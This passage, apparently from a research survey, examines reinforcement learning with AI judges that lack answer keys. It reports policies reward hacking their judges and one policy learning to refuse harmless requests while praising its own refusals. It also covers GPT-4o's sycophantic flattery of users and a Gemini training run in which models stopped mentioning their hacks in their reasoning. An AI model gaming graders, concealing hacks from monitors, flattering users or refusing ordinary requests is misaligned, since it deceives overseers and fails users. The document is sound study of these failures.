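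The table shows eight of the pairs. Accuracy and acceptance are for 200 problems outside the training set, at the start and after 150 steps. The false-positive rates (FPR) are for answers to training problems, at the start and during steps 101 to 150.

| Policy | Judge | Accuracy | Answers accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
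| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. No pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any stage, about one standard error with 200 problems. Larger judges within a family were more robust, but size was not a reliable guide across families. For example, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B started with fairly similar false-positive rates and ended 42 points apart.

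Wang then trained both policies on the correct answers. After 150 steps, the larger one gained 5.4 points on 500 new problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have improved at all. The judges therefore can't be the reason the smaller policy failed to improve, though the weaker judges clearly made it worse.

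For the larger policy, the judges probably held back learning, but the evidence is modest. After 50 steps, the policy had gained 2.6 points when trained with correct answers and 3.5 when trained with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and neither gain was clearly above zero. Later, accuracy kept improving with correct answers but fell back with the judge.

### An improvement that was mostly illusory

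In Wang's runs, accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs before falling, so a developer might at first have thought the runs were going well. For the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

During training, a policy picks each token partly at random to produce varied answers. The accuracies in the table come from always picking the most likely token. Wang tested the policy from that pair both ways on new problems after 50 training steps. Accuracy with random picks had risen by 23 points, but accuracy with the most likely tokens had barely changed. Training had mostly concentrated the policy on answers it already favored, an effect called sharpening. The developer could have gotten most of that gain without training by always picking the most likely token.

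Training on correct answers produced the same early sharpening, so this sharpening doesn't indicate a bad judge. Because of it, though, accuracy on training answers can't show whether the policy is learning anything new from a judge.

### What the judges accepted

Wang examined 220 wrong answers that the judges in 11 of the pairs had accepted. In 127 of them, the first mistake was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it was a misread quantity. Five answers were correct but had been marked wrong because the program that extracted final answers picked the wrong number. In most pairs, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. The mistakes were ordinary ones in fluent solutions, and a policy can produce such solutions without any special trick.

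Other policies have learned cruder exploits. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same generic opening phrase. A developer who reads a few outputs will notice these exploits, but would have to check the mathematics to catch the errors in Wang's runs.

How long a judge keeps rejecting wrong answers during training may depend more on its own ability than on its advantage over the policy. Wang paired a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge about six times its size, and after about 26 steps the judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. A judge about five times the size of its 1.5-billion-parameter policy took about 90 steps to reach that point, despite its smaller advantage. However, the experiment had only 12 pairs, too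 few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about equally well, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that are much more capable than their judges.

All of these models were small, and a larger judge with room to reason might do considerably better.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. They used general chatbot instructions, such as requests for essays, so they measured overall quality rather than correctness. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a large reference model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies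 with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies eventually got almost the highest possible score from the judge they trained with. When that judge did not reason, the stronger judge's scores for the policy rose at first and then fell sharply. Training with a larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. When policies trained with the main reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores kept rising.

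| Judge used in training | Agreement with the stronger judge | Stronger judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the stronger judge's examples | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the stronger judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the stronger judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

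Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement predicted the outcome of training poorly. Training with the highest-agreement judge led to reward hacking, while training with the lowest-agreement judge did not seem to.

The success was less impressive than it looked from the scores. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring policies and found that it consistently refused harmless requests and surrounded each refusal with text that justified and praised it. The stronger judge scored these outputs highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

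The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On creative writing, it beat the benchmark's comparison model about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. When asked for an essay, the policy did not write one, which a person would have noticed.

The small judges had probably inherited the stronger judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that fooled them also fooled the stronger judge. This would explain why reasoning learned without examples of the stronger judge's reasoning did not help. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may be why the outputs fooled both. The results are more useful as evidence of the danger of evaluating a policy with a judge similar to the one that trained it than as evidence on whether reasoning protects a judge.

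Policies scored better with the stronger judge when the judges used in training reasoned for longer. Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring led to worse reward hacking than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 led to the best results. But one of the best-scoring policies fooled the stronger judge, so these results cannot show that longer reasoning led to better answers.

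### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

A rubric divides the judge's task into smaller questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular side effect. The reward is then

reward = total weight of the criteria the judge marks as met / total weight of all criteria

Rubric-based training can fail because the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different developers then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

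Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it did not increase and stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects.

Part of the rise may have happened only because real improvements became rarer, which would make the judge's random mistakes a larger share of the new credits. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

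The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as if they were stated, or gave credit for covering the right general topic. A policy can exploit all three by mentioning many relevant things without getting any of them quite right.

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong medical judge. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The same models judged both times, so the reversal came from the rubric rather than from a difference in the judges' abilities.

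On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. A rubric can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but not every false statement it should avoid. The policy therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

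A stronger judge reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. Better rubrics can also help. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

These results have two main weaknesses. Each configuration had only one training run, and the final evaluators were AI models that may share blind spots with the judges.

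### Where judging without an answer key worked

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) got much better results with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, with a fixed copy of it as the judge. With detailed instructions for the judge, the policy improved by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked the solutions exactly. With three simpler sets of instructions, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The researchers had refined the detailed instructions to reduce false positives, which they could measure only because they had the exact checker. A developer without one might not have known which instructions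 to trust.

The judge also saw only the submitted solution, not the policy's explanation. This removes most of the ways a policy could persuade the judge. In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, the judges read the working as well.

Integrals are also usually easier to check than to solve, since one can differentiate the answer. On simple integrals, the same kind of judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10% of answers. Accuracy still improved during training, even though the false-positive rate gradually rose.

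In a harder test, the model trained on 9,000 practice integrals derived from a university competition exam and judged its own solutions. It scored 43% on the exam, which Simonds and colleagues call an 8% improvement. Even if they mean 8 percentage points, this is fewer than two of the exam's 20 questions.

In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a policy that was already better at these integrals. GPT-4o solved 42% of the exam, while training raised the policy's score from 50% to 67%. A judge therefore does not always have to be better at solving problems than the policy it grades. This is encouraging for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but it does not carry over to questions where the judge can only assess how plausible an answer sounds. The exam is also very short, and Simonds and colleagues stopped training because of the cost while the policy was still improving,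 so they did not find out whether it would later learn to exploit the judge.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Instead of asking a judge, a developer can have the policy answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. A persuasive explanation can't influence this reward, because only the final answers count. But this training can't correct a mistake that the policy makes most of the time, because the reward treats that mistake as the correct answer.

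Suppose the correct answer to a question is 44, and the policy's eight answers are 41, 41, 41, 44, 31, 28, 50 and 36. The three answers of 41 earn the reward and the correct answer does not. On this question, the TPR is 0 and the FPR is 3/7, so J is −0.43 and training favors the wrong answer. If the most common answer had been correct, J would have been 1.

The reward can still be correct more often than the majority answer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards were, since a policy that is usually wrong will correctly receive many rewards of zero even on questions where training favors the wrong answer.

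Training on small sets of questions has produced large gains. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without their answers raised its score on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. Gupta and Joshi warn that the model's earlier training data may have included AIME 2024, so part of the gain could come from memorization. The method may still be useful to a developer who only needs answers to a particular set of questions.

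Longer training on larger datasets usually fails. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on majority votes with rewards based on the policy's confidence in its own answers. Both reinforced the answers the model already favored, and accuracy rose and then fell with every method. According to Gupta and Joshi, even the most stable of these runs collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also reports a sudden and complete collapse after prolonged training.

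He and colleagues found that small datasets prevented collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect its answers to every question in the same way, for example by favoring a particular number. Every question in the training set can push those parameters in the same direction, while parameters that matter for only one question are pushed only by that question. With more questions, a shared tendency can therefore grow faster than anything the model learns about individual questions. In an experiment, removing this shared effect prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. More data is not always harmful, however, because what the model learns from one question can also help it answer others.

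Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems after majority-vote training and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. The models had presumably become more consistent on problems they could already solve some of the time.

### What separated success from failure

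A judge's accuracy is a rough guide to how well it will train a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These judges could see reference answers, so a reference-free judge with 92% accuracy may be less safe. In other work they cite, a judge that applied checklists produced better policies than specialized reward models that had scored higher on a standard benchmark.

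The experiments also differ in how much the policy could have gained by being right. Correct rewards improved the policy far more in Countdown than in Zhou's short-format experiment or in Wang's. The clearest failures therefore came from policies that could not have learned much even from a perfect judge. These failures are weaker evidence about policies with more room to learn, although that room did not prevent the exploitation of three Countdown judges.

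The policy's starting accuracy seems to matter less. Wang's larger policy was right 61% of the time, and its judges still came to accept 54% to 99% of its errors.

It is less clear how much reasoning by the judge helps. Zhou's and Wang's judges could reason only briefly or not at all, and Simonds and colleagues' judges graded answers that needed little checking. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, but on tasks without a correct answer. None of these researchers trained a policy on hard problems against a strong reference-free judge that could reason at length, the setup a developer would be most likely to choose today.

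The time a policy needs to find a judge's weakness also varies greatly. Wang's judges began to fail within about 13 to 50 steps, while the policies trained with reasoning judges needed 700 steps or more before their scores rose sharply. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A run that shows no sign of exploitation after 200 steps may therefore just have been too short.

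## Reports from developers of large models

Developers train much larger models than the ones in these experiments, and often for longer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps. A run of that length gives a policy far more opportunities to find a grader's weaknesses than Wang's 150 steps did. Developers' accounts are therefore worth reading, but they rarely isolate a cause, because companies seldom repeat a large training run with a different grader. Companies also choose which failures to publish.

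### Why DeepSeek limited its learned graders

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for scoring mathematics, code and logic with rules alone. Learned reward models are at risk of reward hacking, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. These reasons are related, since a developer has to retrain a reward model once the policy has learned to exploit it.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that exact rewards work on questions with short answers. It is weaker evidence against learned rewards, because DeepSeek explains why it avoided them but reports no error rates or comparison run.

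R1 also had to handle general requests that no rule can score, so DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the winning and losing answers similar in length so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer longer answers.

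Despite these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It warns that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking, which it documents in a supplement.

Stopping early is a simple remedy, but a developer has to know when to stop. DeepSeek could keep testing R1 on mathematics and programming problems with known answers, while a developer without such tests would see only the rising reward.

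The helpfulness model also output a single number, much like the judges without reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Policies trained with those judges improved and then got worse. DeepSeek's experience with the helpfulness model is therefore weak evidence of how a grader that reasons would have done.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

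An OpenAI update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reward had a sensible basis, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the evidence for it is thin. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI gives no results for a version trained without the ratings and does not say how heavily it weighted them. The ratings are a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change they explain.

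OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The shopping experiment in *RLHS* supports this explanation, since immediate ratings there hardly distinguished a misleading assistant from an honest one. A user who gets encouragement for a bad decision may rate the answer before learning that the decision was bad.

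The failure of OpenAI's review is better documented than the cause of the sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly testing the model with the same kind of judgment it had used to train it. Its other behavior tests also generally looked good, but no pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

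Sycophancy also covers more than persuasive errors. OpenAI does not report whether the updated model gave more wrong answers, or whether users approved of more of them. The case shows that a model can please the people who rate it while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful, but it does not show how often users accept a mistake.

### Training a grader for proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model on mathematics with a learned grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for their final answers often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a grader that is given the problem, the proof and general marking instructions, but no reference solution.

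The training had five main steps:

1. Mathematical experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap got 0.
2. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|, provided that it used the required format.
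3. Experts scored the quality of the grader's reports, and a second grader learned to predict those scores.
4. The first grader trained further, with its reward multiplied by the second grader's score for its report.
5. The policy learned to write proofs through GRPO, with the first grader's score as the main part of its reward.

The second grader closes a loophole in step 2, where the first grader could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score while inventing the faults. Some students in the proof experiments also rejected a bad argument for a bad reason. With the second check, the average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. However, the second grader measured this improvement after helping to train the first, so part of the gain may only reflect that the first grader had learned what the second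 would accept.

Shao and colleagues also made the policy assess its own proofs, because it tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The reward for a proof in the right format became

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score for it, and m is the second grader's score for the policy's self-assessment. The table works out the reward for five cases, assuming that m is 1.

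| Proof | Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The policy earns more reward by admitting a fatal flaw if the grader detects it, but loses almost a quarter of its reward by admitting one that the grader misses. The formula therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the grader can find.

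### Keeping the grader ahead of the policy

Shao and colleagues retrained their grader in each round on new proofs from the improving policy, whereas the judges in Zhou's and Wang's experiments did not learn from the errors they had accepted. At first, experts labeled the new proofs with the help of the grader's reports. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts.

The grader analyzes each proof several times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks the report several times, and the report counts if most checks confirm it. The proof's label is the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that enough confirmed reports gave that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the label is 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

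Repeated analysis helps with faults that the grader finds only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, and the analyses are independent, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. But if the grader never detects a certain kind of fault, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next grader learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

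### What the competition results show

For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
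| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were good enough for gold medals, and the third was 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems had passed every check. On the other problems, the model usually found real faults in its own work.

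This is the best evidence from a developer that a policy can learn difficult mathematics from a grader without an answer key. People marked the final proofs, so the policy could not have earned these scores just by exploiting its grader. However, the grader learned from experts' scores before it replaced them, and a developer would need similar experts to start the process in another subject. All three competitions took place before the paper appeared, so the model may have seen some solutions.

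The results are less informative about the grader's individual verdicts, because a proof that passes 64 checks is more likely to be sound than one that passes a single check. The report of the results doesn't give the grader's true positive rate or false positive rate. It also doesn't compare the policy with one trained without the second grader or without retraining, so it is unclear which part of the procedure prevented reward hacking, or how much of the success came from the extensive search.

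Some of the other results are much weaker evidence. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, but DeepSeek's grader scored all three models. Unlike its competitors, DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy a version of that grader.

### Model graders in newer systems

Developers now use model graders for much more than proofs. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against a rubric during training. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on the model's own comparisons between pairs of answers. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of such comparisons.

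A policy that grades itself may accept the mistakes it tends to make, as the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' tests did. A tournament avoids the ties that made GPT-5's scores less useful, but it always has a winner, so if every candidate is wrong, the most persuasive one may get the highest reward.

Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports whether the scores from these judges are calibrated. They work for a company that built a competing reward model, so they have an interest in making this point. Calibration matters less for a tournament, which uses only the order of the answers, but a developer would still need to know how often the winner is correct.

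A few hundred labels can be enough to measure a grader's accuracy. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested two graders on 450 hand-labeled attempts by AI agents at phone tasks, such as updating contacts or scheduling events.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72% | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Full checker | 98% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The full checker compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions, and uses an AI judge only for flexible parts such as the wording of a message. The figures imply that the AI judge alone accepted about a third of the failed attempts, giving it a J of about 0.50, while the full checker accepted less than 1%. Froger and colleagues built the checker for a benchmark and did not report a training run with it, but other developers could publish the same kind of figures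 for the graders they train with.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

A grader can also make a policy's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

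During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is the fall in how often the terms appeared, which differs from the fall in admitted hacks because a model can use several terms in one answer or use them without hacking. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, and their number also grew by 26%. The hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. A developer who monitored the run by searching for those terms would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

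In a comparison run at Google, the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The other developers' accounts mostly lack such a comparison. The result supports Google's interpretation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. However, the comparison Cheng quotes covers only these mentions, so it does not show whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking. The effect may also be smaller in other companies' models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

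Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. DeepSeek had taken a similar precaution by scoring only R1's final summary for helpfulness, but its safety reward also covered the reasoning and could have created the same pressure. The DeepSeekMath-V2 formula also gives the policy an incentive not to mention faults the grader has missed.

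## Tests of ways to make graders more reliable

DeepSeek kept its proof grader useful by retraining it on the policy's newest proofs, which required experts and a lot of computing power. Most other remedies keep an existing grader and change how it reaches a verdict or what information it receives.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried commit-first grading on the short arithmetic answers that self-play produced. The judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 72% of the wrong answers when instructed only to recompute each solution. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first and could accept only a matching one, even though it still saw the submitted solution. Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same way, and its J rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

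Zhou also tried hiding the whole submitted solution from the judge, which then had to solve each problem itself. On 1,319 problems, this judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When it supplied the reward in a new round of self-play, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy could no longer gain by being persuasive, but its arithmetic accuracy stayed flat.

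Zhou attributes the improvement to removing anchoring, but extra room to reason may explain part of it. The ordinary judge had only 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Zhou did not report a comparison that gave both judges the same room to reason.

A blind solution depends only on the question, so the judge can use one solution to grade all eight answers in a GRPO group. The solution is in effect an answer key, and it is only as good as the judge's own problem solving.

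The method also requires answers that software can check for a match. Two correct programs rarely look alike, so in Zhou's coding test the judge sketched its own algorithm and then scored the submitted program. The table shows the judge-truth gap after each judge picked the program it scored highest out of 16 for each problem.

| Judge | Ordinary grading | After sketching an algorithm | After writing a full program |
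|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points | 66.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points | 23.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 22.5 points | 19.7 points |

The smallest judge got worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved, but its gap of 23 points was still large, and a judge nearly twice its size did little better. Without an exact match, a judge can write a good solution and still accept a bad one.

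### Asking several judges

Zhou also had Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B grade the same arithmetic answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. This panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterward, while its J fell from 0.31 to 0.09. Those figures come from the mildest of three runs, and the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play on average across the runs.

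The panel failed mainly because each judge had a high false-positive rate on these answers. Shared errors contributed less. After self-play, the judges' individual false-positive rates were 91%, 57% and 92%. Three independent judges with those rates would all accept the same wrong answer 47% of the time, so correlation added only 8 points.

In that experiment, only one of the three judges had supplied the reward. When Zhou trained the policy on the panel's unanimous verdict, the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

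Panels look better when no policy has trained against them. When judging ordinary programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, a panel of three judges accepted 16% of the wrong ones, while its strictest member alone accepted 26%. The panel's rate was still more than twice the rate for independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much accuracy a panel loses because its members share errors. Its nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as the truth. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%, because the weaker judges outvoted it.

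Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Telling the judges to reason first made their errors more similar and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some of these errors are debatable, since people disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

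The best stable method of combining the votes closed only 11% of the shortfall from independent voting.

Choosing more varied judges can also lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right on 93.3% of one set of comparisons. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right on only 91.5%. On a safety dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

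### Giving the judge a critic

A critic can point to a specific flaw in an answer, whereas another judge adds only another opinion of it. Checking a claimed flaw may be easier than finding it. This is part of the reasoning behind *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner.

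Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Some of the benefit in the first paper therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

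In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The comparison condition had only the proposer's defense. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones.

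| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solved alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 points |

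In the three pairings with large gains, the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. The last row is the most encouraging because Gemini 3 Flash could check a critic's claim that an answer contradicted one of the puzzle's grids, even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. Commit-first grading would have been nearly useless at that solve rate.

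In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's claims without checking them. Both problems occurred together, so the five pairings cannot show which matters more. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

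### Training with a critic

A critic that helps a judge grade fixed answers may not help once the policy and the critic are both learning what the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems and a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems itself and did not change during training.

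The same policy played both solver and critic. After reading a solution and a critique, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the share that it was incorrect.

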